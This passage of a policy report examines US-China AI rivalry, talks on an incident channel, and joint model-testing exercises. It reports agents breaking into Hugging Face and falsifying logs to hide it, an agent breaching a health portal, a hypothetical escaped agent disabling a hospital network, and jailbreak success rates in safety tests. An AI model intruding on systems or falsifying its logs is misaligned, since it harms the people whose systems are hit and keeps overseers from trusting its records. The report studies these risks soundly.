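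Beijing can learn less about American models. CAISI and AISI tested the closed models with some safeguards switched off, in versions the public cannot use. A Chinese institute that bought ordinary access would have to test the model with its safeguards on, and could underestimate how dangerous it would be without them. The institute also could not study the weights.

A rival can still learn from a closed model by collecting its answers and training another model on them, a practice called distillation. Many people in the industry think this explains much of China's progress, though several Chinese laboratories deny it. Graylin argues that most laboratories do it, and that American firms catch Chinese ones more easily than the reverse because queries to American models pass through American servers. Chinese laboratories can't see queries to their open models when users run them privately.

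According to the newsletter Interconnects, the focus on distillation overlooks another way of catching up. Leading American laboratories pay very high prices for new training environments (practice tasks that a model learns from by trial and error), and other laboratories buy them later at a steep discount. *On Kimi K3*, by thezvi, argues that Moonshot clearly copied from Anthropic's models, but that this is far from the whole explanation for Kimi K3.

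Anthropic described stronger defences against distillation in October, and American firms now hide more of their models' reasoning. If distillation was the main source of Chinese progress, the gap between American and Chinese models should widen over the coming year. But it will be hard to tell whether these defences caused any widening, because Washington restricted Chinese access to rented chips at almost the same time.

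Outsiders can also track a country's AI capacity by counting its chips. According to Caixin Global's summary of the Stanford report, the United States depends entirely on factories in Taiwan for its advanced chips, so a monitor would have few places to start counting. Satellites can find the large data centres where the chips end up, but cannot show what the chips are computing. China's move to its own chips will make monitoring harder. DeepSeek is already adapting its software to chips made by the Chinese technology company Huawei, which American and Taiwanese sales records will not cover.

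It is hard to judge how much spies can add, because governments rarely disclose what they know. Graylin writes that neither government knew much about DeepSeek's innovations before they became famous in January 2025. He also mentions reports that unauthorised people had gained access to Mythos, and that the source code of Anthropic's programming tool had leaked by accident. Some secrets do get out, but a government cannot rely on learning the important ones in time.

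Training methods and internal use remain the hardest things to see. The Stanford report found that the most capable models were the least transparent, as their developers withheld training code, datasets and model sizes. Qian cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis of how OpenAI and Anthropic divide their computing power. The share for pre-training, in which a model learns from a large body of text, was projected to fall from 67 per cent in early 2024 to 7 per cent in late 2026, while the share for post-training, which refines the model afterwards, rose from about 5 to 55 per cent. A monitor who watched only for one enormous pre-training run would miss most of this work.

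The evidence on what rivals can see supports the theory of shared rules quite firmly for released models, but supports the realists about as firmly for unreleased ones. A government that fears the worst about a rival's unreleased models has little evidence to reassure it.

### How many developers matter

Few companies build the strongest models. Interconnects counted four substantial providers of closed models, though open models were far more numerous. The Stanford report counted 50 top models from the United States and 30 from China in 2025, but many of these came from the same companies.

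Graylin describes the Chinese laboratories as fierce commercial rivals that compete with one another more than they coordinate against the United States. He says the Chinese state can still direct them when it sees a vital interest, and that it has recently pushed some to adapt their models to Chinese chips before release. Beijing could therefore probably make its leading firms keep an agreement, and it would need to do so because their interests differ from its own.

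Many more people can use a capable model than can build one. Kimi K3 takes up about 1.5 terabytes, and Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that the configuration Mozilla lists needs 64 or more specialised chips. Most people who download it cannot run it themselves, but they can rent it from a company that does. Smaller models are much cheaper. AISI estimated that one long run on its simulated networks cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus models and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, though DeepSeek's model got less far.

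The United States also produces such models. Raschka found that Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was about six months behind the closed frontier on 3 December. A deal to control the spread of dangerous abilities would therefore have to bind American publishers as well as Chinese ones.

The supply of chips is more concentrated than the industry that uses them. This concentration gives Washington leverage and makes the largest projects easier to count. According to Tom's Hardware, Huawei's forthcoming Ascend 950DT can do 2 quadrillion low-precision calculations a second, compared with 50 quadrillion for Nvidia's Rubin R200, which also has twice the memory. China can make up some of the difference by using more chips and more electricity, but Qian considers advanced chips and memory the main limit on its computing power.

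These numbers moderately support the theory of shared rules at the frontier, because two governments have authority over nearly all the leading developers, and a rule is easier to agree on and monitor among a few parties. That support weakens within months of a model's release, once open models match it and anyone with a credit card can use one. Given Snidal's point about relative gains, having so few parties may make an agreement easier to run without making either government more willing to sign it.

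## What Washington and Beijing have done and what they believe

Neither government can see much of the other's unreleased AI work, so each has to judge the other partly by its actions. Since 2024 these have included limits on chips and accusations of theft, but also summits and formal talks on AI. Competitive and cooperative acts have often come within days of each other:

| Date | Competition | Cooperation |
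|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | | First formal talks on AI, in Geneva |
| November 2024 | | Biden and Xi affirm human control over the use of nuclear weapons |
| Spring 2026 | White House memo accuses Chinese entities of stealing American AI | Beijing summit, 13–15 May |
| September 2026 | US agencies accuse six Chinese firms of copying models (8th) | New AI dialogue opens (20th), followed by the Washington summit |
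| November 2026 | US restricts rented computing power abroad (16th) | Military crisis talks (2nd–3rd), Shenzhen meeting (19th) |
| 30 November 2026 | US warns firms about doing business in China, and China restricts exports of advanced robots | |

### Chips and copying

The United States began restricting sales of its most advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and has changed the limits several times since. According to Bessent, the best chip Chinese companies can now buy is Nvidia's second-tier H200, and only with a licence. The November rule restricts their main alternative, renting better chips in data centres outside China.

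The Commerce Department issued that rule, but the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote it, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. Bessent, who runs the Treasury, also leads the American side in the AI talks, so Chinese officials have little reason to dismiss the rule as the work of a rival department.

On 1 December China's commerce ministry called the restrictions an attempt to suppress Chinese AI (Global Times, *China firmly opposes US 'business risk advisory'*). On the same day Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's top policy official, said that the United States was not "pursuing the strangulation of China", but added that Washington insisted on a favourable balance of power in the region (The Korea Times, *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says*, 2026). In Kydd's terms, Colby's reassurance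 is a weak signal because a hostile government could easily offer it. The chip rule costs American firms and their partners business, so Beijing will probably give it more weight.

Bessent also said that China had ordered few H200s because it was trying to build its own chips, although he thought it was probably many years behind. If Beijing wanted as much computing power as possible this year, it would presumably let its firms buy the chips. It may expect Washington to block the sales later, since no American president can promise that they will continue. Chinese firms may also have needed fewer H200s while they could rent better chips abroad. Orders over the coming months should help show which explanation matters more. According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese commentators generally agree that further restrictions will only push Chinese firms towards self-sufficiency.

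The other main dispute is about copying. By the time of the Beijing summit in May, Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, had accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI from American companies, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026). In September three US agencies accused six Chinese companies of copying American models by distillation. Beijing objected but still attended the AI talks twelve days later, according to *中美AI具体谈了什么* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网). The US Treasury has since imposed sanctions on Chinese AI start-ups and investors over alleged theft of trade secrets. Beijing says the allegation has no factual basis.

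### From Geneva to Shenzhen

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Biden and Xi met in Lima and, according to the White House, "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* notes that China's official summary made the same point. The commitment is narrow, and neither side agreed to let the other check compliance.

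Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026 and agreed to build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Chinese and American analysts drew different conclusions from the meeting. Fudan University (2026), in Shanghai, thought it had helped move AI into a more pragmatic framework for talks. *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, interpreted Xi's emphasis on stability as a way to buy time and head off new tariffs and export controls.

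The AI talks began in New York on 20 September, as part of trade negotiations. Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the two sides left chip controls out of the talks and that Beijing did not immediately say whether it accepted the proposal. Xi then visited Washington, and each government published its own account of what they had agreed. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) quotes the two texts, which are almost identical. The countries would hold a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits", meet again in November (the American text says "by November"), and set up a channel for communicating about incidents.

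These texts commit the governments to very little. Neither promised to report any particular event, share test results, delay a model or let anyone inspect a laboratory.

The White House also said that both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". China's text kept "AI", and its foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*. If the governments ever wrote a binding rule on "super intelligence", it could cover every chatbot or no existing system, because many researchers use the term only for systems far more capable than people.

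Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen on 19 November to draw up an action plan for strategic stability, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on "joint guardrails" and that both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", according to Frudd's *Bessent* (2026). Trump did not say what the guardrails were.

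| Subject | What supports it | What remains undefined |
|---|---|---|
| Human control over nuclear use (2024) | Statements by both governments | How either side would show that it complies |
| AI dialogue (September 2026) | Texts from both governments | Who attends, and whether it can decide anything |
| Incident channel (September 2026) | Texts from both governments | What counts as an incident, who answers and what follows |
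| Exchange of testing practices (November 2026) | Bessent's statement that he expects it | Which tests and which models |
| Human involvement in military AI decisions (November 2026) | Bessent's account, and a general Chinese statement on human control | Which decisions, and what counts as involvement |
| Joint guardrails (November 2026) | Trump's account | What they are |

### What a warning would involve

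Suppose an AI agent escapes from an American company's test and disables a hospital network in Shanghai. The company has to notice and tell Washington. An American official has to decide that the event is serious enough to report, then reach someone in Beijing with the authority to act. That person has to judge whether it was an accident before the two sides can work together to stop the agent.

Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, said both governments would first need domestic rules requiring companies to report serious incidents, as well as technical staff. By mid-November neither government had said publicly who would run the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

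Specialists disagree about when a government should use it. Triolo suggested that an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to systems in either country could be one trigger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm. During a safety exercise, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, and Australia said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Similar break-ins by an agent from one country into the other's systems would meet Triolo's standard but might not meet Chan's.

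The two governments also have to settle who applies the standard. According to Huxiu's commentary, this is the main disagreement, and Beijing is unwilling to let Washington alone decide what counts as a serious threat. Schelling's work suggests choosing a line that both can recognise without much judgement. "Any unauthorised entry by an AI agent" is closer to such a line than "a serious threat to national security", although it would produce many more alerts.

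A warning would help only if the other side believed it, and a government that had attacked deliberately could use the channel to claim the attack was an accident. Logs of what the agent did might support an honest warning. But the agents that broke into Hugging Face falsified logs to hide their activity, so investigators would need records that an agent could not alter. A company might not want to share these records because they could reveal how its systems work. Triolo thought how long the channel lasted would depend on how well the two sides protected sensitive information.

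### Who decides in a military operation

Bessent gave three versions of the Shenzhen understanding on military AI. He said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" made by AI, that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions", and that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. The first version covers an AI system that picks out a single truck as a target, but the other two may not. According to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, the Chinese foreign ministry said that the countries should keep AI under human control and did not mention limits on particular military systems. The article also asks whether a commander could approve a whole operation at once or would have to confirm each strike.

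In 2026, the American military nearly boarded a Chinese cargo ship because of an AI chatbot's error, according to Huxiu's summary of a CNN report based on four sources. A military analyst used the chatbot to study the ship, which was in the Middle East during the war with Iran, and the chatbot wrongly reported that it was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. Aircraft had taken off and special forces had assembled to board the ship when a senior analyst reread the report and found that it had no basis. The Pentagon declined to comment on CNN's report.

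People were involved at every stage of that operation, so it would have met Bessent's standard even if the boarding had gone ahead. A more useful rule would require someone to check the AI's evidence before forces move. The two governments could write such a rule without slowing AI development, but neither could easily tell whether the other followed it.

CNN published its report two days before Bessent made his proposal for alerts in New York. Huxiu's commentary links the two events, but neither government has. Bessent's proposal may have been ready long before the report appeared.

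### The November session

The next session of the dialogue was due on 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* in Taiwan's 聯合新聞網. Neither government appears to have announced by 5 December whether it took place, and no result has become public. By contrast, China's commerce ministry announced the two countries' agricultural working group meeting in Beijing the day after it ended, according to Global Times' *1st meeting of agricultural working group under China-US Board of Trade*.

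The silence may mean that the governments postponed the session, or held it privately because the subject is sensitive. They may also have counted the presidents' talks in Shenzhen as the promised exchange. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) had suggested in September that the American text seemed to refer to that meeting.

Beijing had given few details beforehand. When a reporter asked in October when the dialogue would meet and whether senior officials would attend, a foreign ministry spokeswoman referred the question to the responsible department, according to 华尔街见闻's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行*.

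Another weakness of the dialogue is its link to trade talks. China's commerce ministry described the September session as part of the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Their trade truce expires in January, and the Trump administration has threatened to double a planned 20 per cent tariff if the trade talks collapse, according to The Business Times' *China rejects US business-risk warning, says curbs hurt firms*. Keohane argued that handling several issues together can help states reach a deal. But it can also let a tariff dispute interrupt talks about dangerous AI.

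Military talks have been more regular. Officers discussed crisis communication in Washington on 2 and 3 November and maritime safety in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November. But a separate memorandum on preventing accidents, which Beijing disclosed after the September summit, remains unfinished. The Korea Times cites a report that disagreements within the American administration have slowed it.

### The reasons each side gives

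Bessent's view that the talks are possible because China is behind fits his other public statements. He told CNBC after Shenzhen that "We must stay ahead", and that the best defence against dangerous Chinese models was for American laboratories to remain at the frontier. This is another example of the security dilemma, because Beijing sees a rival trying to keep a lasting advantage in tools that can also be used to attack.

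Trump said that the United States was leading "by a lot" and that "whoever wins SI wins". The best public estimates put the lead at three to eight months. If Trump believes both of his statements, he has reason to avoid any agreement that would slow American firms. But he also said he was open to "reasonable" rules, provided they did not "destroy trillions of dollars of value". Together, his remarks suggest that he would accept cheap safeguards but reject a broad pause.

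According to Asia Times, Chinese state media and some commentators gave the opposite explanation, that Washington had called for the talks because it feared Beijing was gaining the upper hand. Each side can therefore believe that the other agreed to talk because its position was weak. Fearon's bargaining model suggests that this could delay an agreement, since a government that expects a stronger position later has reason to hold out.

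The governments also disagree about where the rules should come from. Kratsios wrote that talks with China "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" and rejected any "globalist scheme of control" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Three days after the Washington summit ended, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI and that China would keep talking to the United States directly (Xinhua, 2026, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*). A two-country arrangement is therefore the most likely common ground, though Beijing may keep asking to extend it and Washington may see that as a trap.

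Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes Xinhua on Xi's call in Shenzhen for human control of AI. Neither that call nor the September text includes a promise to develop AI more slowly. Beijing's complaints about chip controls also suggest that it would see an American proposal to slow down as an attempt to hold China back, particularly if the controls stayed in place.

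The two governments agree more about dangers from outside their rivalry. Bessent has said that future talks could cover uncontrollable AI agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. At the 10 November dinner where Bessent described his plan to exchange testing practices, China's ambassador, Xie Feng, called for the two countries to cooperate more on trade and technology and manage their differences carefully. The summary of Xie's speech in 凤凰网's *贝森特：美方将在APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”事宜* (2026) does not mention testing.

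### The firms that want to slow down

The heads of several American AI firms have gone further than either government. Amodei's call in September for slower development won support from rival companies, and concern in the industry has kept growing. On 22 November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that it was "hard to imagine" people keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than they were, according to VOA. He argued that researchers would have to leave their "default path", but still wanted to develop the technology. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic congresswoman, responded by calling for an urgent pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence.

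Amodei argues that firms can slow down only by as much as they lead, so their room to slow down depends on national policy. Stronger chip controls and better defences against copying could widen the American lead and give the laboratories more time for safety work. But they also give Beijing more reason to build its own chips and to doubt that Washington wants a shared slowdown. If American firms paused while Chinese firms kept working, the extra time would run out.

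In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), Gilad Abiri proposed that the American and Chinese governments next discuss a rule on what developers must do before releasing a model. Such a rule would be less ambitious than a slowdown. It would fit Bessent's plan to exchange testing practices, and each government could enforce it on its own companies. Fudenberg and Koh's model suggests a limit to the rule's value, since a firm could still race in secret with unreleased models.

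### What documents, polls and the "race" story reveal

Policy documents suggest that the two countries share many concerns about AI. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 40 AI policy and corporate governance documents from both countries in their original languages. It found strong or moderate overlap in concerns about the transparency of algorithms and the reliability of AI systems. Both sets of documents also supported involving many kinds of people and organisations in governance.

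This is useful evidence about which subjects might be easy to discuss. It is weaker evidence about whether the two governments would restrain themselves, because an official can support reliable AI without giving up any national power. Two governments could use the same words about safety and still each prefer to build the strongest system first.

Chinese people appear to view AI more favourably than Americans do. In the polling firm Ipsos's *AI Monitor* (2024), 83 per cent of Chinese respondents and 39 per cent of Americans agreed that AI products and services had more benefits than drawbacks. Ipsos interviewed about 1,000 people online in each country, and its Chinese sample was more urban, educated and prosperous than the population. This probably does not explain the whole gap, but the figures do not measure how many Chinese people want a race with the United States.

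Americans are cautious about AI but also want their country to lead in it. In a 2025 survey of 3,128 American adults by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington policy group, 80 per cent wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if development slowed, while 9 per cent wanted development to go as fast as possible. About four in five also said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. Respondents might accept a slowdown only if China slowed too, or they might accept safety rules whatever China did.

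Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that talk of an "AI race" could be dangerous even if no race was under way, because it could encourage governments to cut corners on safety and make it harder for them to discuss shared problems. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that there was little evidence of a Chinese government effort to win a race to AGI, and that American advocates were using the idea to argue for faster development.

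Their argument has a strong theoretical basis, since in a trust dilemma a false belief that the rival is racing can start a race. But the race story could be true even if some people benefit from it, so judging it requires evidence about what China is doing.

### Is China racing for superintelligence?

Several Chinese companies openly aim to build AI that equals or exceeds human abilities. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in a 2024 interview that the company's goal was AGI. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, described AGI as a stage on the way to superintelligence. China's government announced in 2017 that it wanted the country to be the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. China's military is also trying to use AI to make decisions faster than its enemies, according to Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, quoted by VOA.

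On the other reading, Beijing wants economic growth and independence from American technology more than it wants to build superintelligence first. The AI plan China's cabinet issued in August 2025 focuses on use, with targets for AI devices and agents to reach more than 70 per cent of their potential use by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030. Chinese firms have also published many of their best models for anyone to download, which a state seeking a secret and decisive lead would be unlikely to allow. The low demand for H200s fits this reading, although it could also be part of a longer race.

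The second reading fits the public evidence about the government better, while the first accurately describes the ambitions of some firms. A company that pursues superintelligence to beat its commercial rivals can still produce a system that alarms Washington. China's companies are close enough to the frontier to hope to catch up, and Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks this makes cooperation harder.

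Washington's best response also depends on how dangerous it thinks the technology is. Suppose an American official thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that China would hold back if the United States did. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, that chance is too low to justify a pause if losing control would be twice as bad as a safe win would be good, but high enough if it would be four times as bad.

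Some future actions would distinguish the two readings more clearly than speeches do. If Beijing began a crash programme, it would probably pool chips that competing companies now hold, move leading researchers into one project, and stop firms from publishing their strongest models. Chinese officials could look for similar changes in the United States. Moving chips and researchers into a single state project would be a stronger sign than tighter secrecy, because either government could also tighten secrecy in response to theft.

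## Joint testing of AI models so far

Nine countries and the European Union have practised testing AI models together since 2024 through what is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members are Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. China is not a member, and Chinese institutes have built their own tests.

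### From safety to measurement

The US Commerce Secretary, Gina Raimondo, launched the network in Seoul in May 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In its founding statement, members promised "complementarity and interoperability" between their institutes but set no specific goals, according to CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024). CSIS thought shared definitions could spare companies from proving a product safe by ten different measures in ten places. It also saw the network as a way for the US government to shape the rules that American developers would face abroad.

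In December 2025 the members dropped "safety" from the name and Britain became coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The US government had moved away from the word earlier that year. Dodge and Hochberg write that Vice-President JD Vance told a summit in Paris he was "not here this morning to talk about AI safety". The Commerce Department then renamed the American institute CAISI, dropping "safety" from its name.

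The new purpose probably made it easier for the United States to stay in the network, because governments can work together on measuring models even if they disagree about how tightly to regulate them. But it did not open the network to China. In *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*, NIST, the American standards agency that houses CAISI, presented the network's work partly as a way to counter authoritarian influence.

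### Three institutes test one model

The pilot exercise in late 2024 is the clearest check on whether different institutes get the same result. As the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) reported, the American, British and Singaporean institutes each tested Meta's open model Llama 3.1 405B on school maths problems and on a reading test that includes unanswerable questions. Both tests were already easy for the best models, but the aim was to compare the testers. Each score is out of 100:

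| Institute | Maths | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9, corrected to 96.2 | 77.5 |
| Britain | 94.8 | 73.3 |
| United States | 96.4 | 82.7 |

Singapore's first maths score implied an error rate of about 10 per cent, nearly three times the American figure. After sharing their code and logs, the teams traced the gap to differences in how their software extracted the final answer from the model's text and how much space they allowed the model for its reasoning. Once they had dealt with these differences, the scores nearly matched.

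The reading scores differed because the Americans told the model to reason step by step and spent extra time refining their instructions, while the other two teams gave it basic instructions. Neither approach was a mistake, so debugging could not close the gap. If a treaty had set a limit of 80, the model would have scored above it in the American test and below it in the other two. The teams suggested that institutes could agree on their methods in advance, and found it useful to report a range of scores from different set-ups.

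### Testing in ten languages

The next exercise, published in February 2025, tested whether a model's safeguards work as well in other languages as in English. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results. The members translated more than 6,000 prompts, and Singapore ran them on two open models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2, in ten languages. Some prompts were requests for help with crimes, private information or copyright violations, and others were attempts to override the model's instructions.

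On average, human reviewers found 85.1 per cent of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7 per cent of the other's. Results were slightly worse in most other languages than in English. Japan's institute found a much larger gap in one category, where attempts to override one model's instructions succeeded 63.7 per cent of the time in Japanese and 26.3 per cent in English.

A third AI model also graded the answers. It disagreed with the human reviewers on 18.9 per cent of the Japanese answers, 15 per cent of the Telugu ones and 10.6 per cent of the Mandarin ones. In one French test, a model had to keep the password "Delta012" secret. It replied that it could not reveal the password, but that the password was not "Delta012". The automatic grader passed this answer even though it disclosed the password.

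National law affected the grading too. One prompt tested whether a model would help someone infringe the copyright on a T. S. Eliot poem, but the Canadian reviewers pointed out that the copyright had expired in Canada in 2016. A shared test of harmful requests therefore needs either prompts that are harmful everywhere or different answer keys for different countries.

Britain also tested Mistral Large on two sets of hacking tasks, one of them written by France. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) reports that, having learned from the pilot, the members agreed on the prompts for these tasks beforehand, so they did not have to reconcile their logs afterwards.

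### Testing agents

Nine members took part in the third exercise, published in July 2025. The United States did not, although the testers used an American version of one of the hacking tests. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks.

Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of private information, with 156 tasks in each of nine languages. The agents behaved far less safely than the chat models in the previous exercise. One agent passed 33 to 57 per cent of its tasks, depending on the language, and the other passed 14 to 35 per cent. Two AI graders disagreed with the human reviewers on 15 to 41 per cent of tasks. This time the organisers kept the automatic grades off the reviewers' main worksheet to avoid influencing their judgements.

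These pass rates reflect competence as well as safety. Agents often failed harmless tasks because they could not use the tools. Canada's reviewers found that agents working in Farsi often started a harmful task but could not finish it. The reviewers expected these agents to become less safe in Farsi as they became more capable.

In the hacking part, the institutes of Britain, the EU and Australia tested two open models on 119 puzzles, with ten attempts at each. Each institute then varied some settings. Doubling the limit on how much text a model could process, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (the fragments into which models divide text), barely improved the results. On the easier of the two puzzle sets, the models solved about half the puzzles on some attempts but not on others, so their scores would depend on how many attempts were allowed.

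Faults in the test environment also affected the scores. A keyword search found signs of such faults in 13 per cent of one model's failed attempts and 40 per cent of the other's. One puzzle gave the wrong file name, which caused four of ten attempts to fail. Two governments that ran the same faulty test could therefore agree on an inaccurate score.

Some members took part without running any models. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined the recorded role of every member in all three exercises and found that the institutes leading each exercise also ran the tests. Kenya wrote new fraud tasks for the agent exercise, but Singapore ran them. Kenya and Canada have no documented runs in any exercise. The participant lists therefore overstate how many institutes have confirmed a result themselves. Adan and colleagues found no published exercise after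 July 2025.

### The guidance of July 2026

The network published its first best-practice guidance in July 2026. It is for outside evaluators who assess models for governments and businesses, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026). UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists its four subjects:

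- Choosing a test that suits the purpose of the evaluation.
- Making results comparable, by attending to the settings under which a model runs and the criteria for scoring it.
- Capability elicitation, or the work of getting a model to perform at its best.
- Running the test, keeping logs and finding faults.

The exercises show why the guidance covers test settings. A reader who does not know the settings cannot tell whether the gap between scores of 73 and 83 comes from the model or the method. Comparable settings would also make it harder for a developer to get a low score by testing under unfavourable ones.

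Giving every model the same instructions makes results easier to compare, but the instructions may suit one model better than another and hide what the second can do. An evaluator looking for dangerous capabilities needs to adapt the instructions to each model and record the changes.

None of the four subjects is a threshold for danger, and developers do not have to follow the guidance. The network built the guidance on a document by the American standards agency, which was the main starting point for NAAIMES (2026). This fits Krasner's view that powerful states shape the standards others adopt, although British and Singaporean institutes led most of the exercises.

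### Testing in China

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry, has tested models with an alliance of Chinese companies since April 2024. In July 2025 it published results on how safely 15 models write code, according to *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026) in ChinAI, a newsletter that translates Chinese writing on AI. Nine of the models came from Alibaba, four from Zhipu (now Z.ai) and two from DeepSeek. CAICT rated two as high risk, nine as medium, three as low and one as "controllable".

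CAICT and Ant Group also examined DeepSeek's R1 and found that 6 per cent of its reasoning involved sensitive content. For its 2026 programme, CAICT invited companies to register their models for tests in June and July, after which it would issue certificates and publish results. It anonymised most of its earlier results, so customers could not use them to avoid a risky model.

Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, tested for more extreme dangers. Its *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) covers 18 models and seven risk areas: hacking, biological and chemical weapons, persuasion and manipulation, AI research without human control, deception, self-replication, and collusion between models. The laboratory set a "yellow line" for early warning and a "red line" for intolerable danger. No model crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow line for hacking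 or uncontrolled AI research. Most crossed the yellow line for persuasion, and the laboratory could not rule out that most had also crossed it for biological and chemical risks. The tested models were from mid-2025, and current models have far surpassed them.

China's national cybersecurity standards committee, known as TC260, wrote the most concrete tests. Its February 2024 requirements for public chatbots list 31 risks. A company must keep at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90 per cent of a sample of answers must be acceptable. The chatbot must refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions it should refuse, and no more than 5 per cent of those it should answer. A national standard based on these requirements took effect in November 2025.

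China therefore has strict numerical tests for what a chatbot tells the public, but looser rules on the dangers that might matter in an AI race. ChinAI's summary of an interview with Zhang Linghan, a Beijing law professor, describes China's rules for frontier AI as relying mainly on researchers' ethics and fast reports to the government. These rules do not require regular attempts to break a model's safeguards.

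### Where the risk lists overlap

| Risk | Members of the network | Chinese testers |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Two of the three joint exercises, and national tests | Shanghai AI Laboratory |
| Biological and chemical weapons | American and British national tests | Shanghai AI Laboratory |
| Overriding a model's safeguards or instructions | Two of the three joint exercises | CAICT |
| Deception and self-replication | British national tests | Shanghai AI Laboratory |
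| Political content | CAISI has counted how often Chinese models repeat Beijing's narratives | TC260 tests for violations of "core socialist values" |

The risks the two sides test for overlap most on hacking, weapons and weak safeguards. On political content they test for nearly opposite faults, so a common test would have to leave it out. Even when both sides test for the same risk, they may measure it differently. For example, a "yellow line" for hacking in Shanghai and a completed attack on a simulated British network are different measures, and a result on one can't be converted into a result on the other.

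Some Chinese specialists want to close this gap. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report from the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, calls for coordinated evaluations that produce "comparable, interpretable and reviewable evidence". Zeng Yi of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge led the work, and staff from CAICT, Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent contributed. The report leaves out military AI. It also does not represent any government's position, so it is better evidence that Chinese experts would welcome comparable tests than that the Chinese government would accept them.

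### Rival venues

Several other bodies could set rules for testing AI. China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and China offered Shanghai as its headquarters. Dodge and Hochberg describe it as a rival to the American and British institutes, in which Beijing would set the rules. They oppose AI arms control altogether, and an AI model largely wrote that part of their article. But their concern shows how easily some Americans could dismiss even a good test from this organisation.

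France led the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security in November 2026. Its signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and agreed to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026).

| Venue | Who is in | Who is out | What it offers |
|---|---|---|---|
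| Paris Call | Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft | The United States, China, Google and Meta | A voluntary pledge |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | China, which proposed it | The United States | Cooperation on AI development and rules |
| UN scientific panel on AI | 40 experts, who serve as individuals | No country, but Washington voted against appointing the members | Summaries of evidence |
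| ISO and IEC, the main international standards bodies | National standards bodies, including those of the United States and China | Governments and firms take part only through them | Voluntary technical standards |

Of these, only the standards bodies have both countries as willing participants. In 2023 they published ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how an organisation manages AI, and China adopted it as a national standard the following year. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had been certified under the standard. Firms in both countries can therefore follow the same standard, but it covers a company's procedures and does not measure how dangerous a model is.

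### Is there a focal point?

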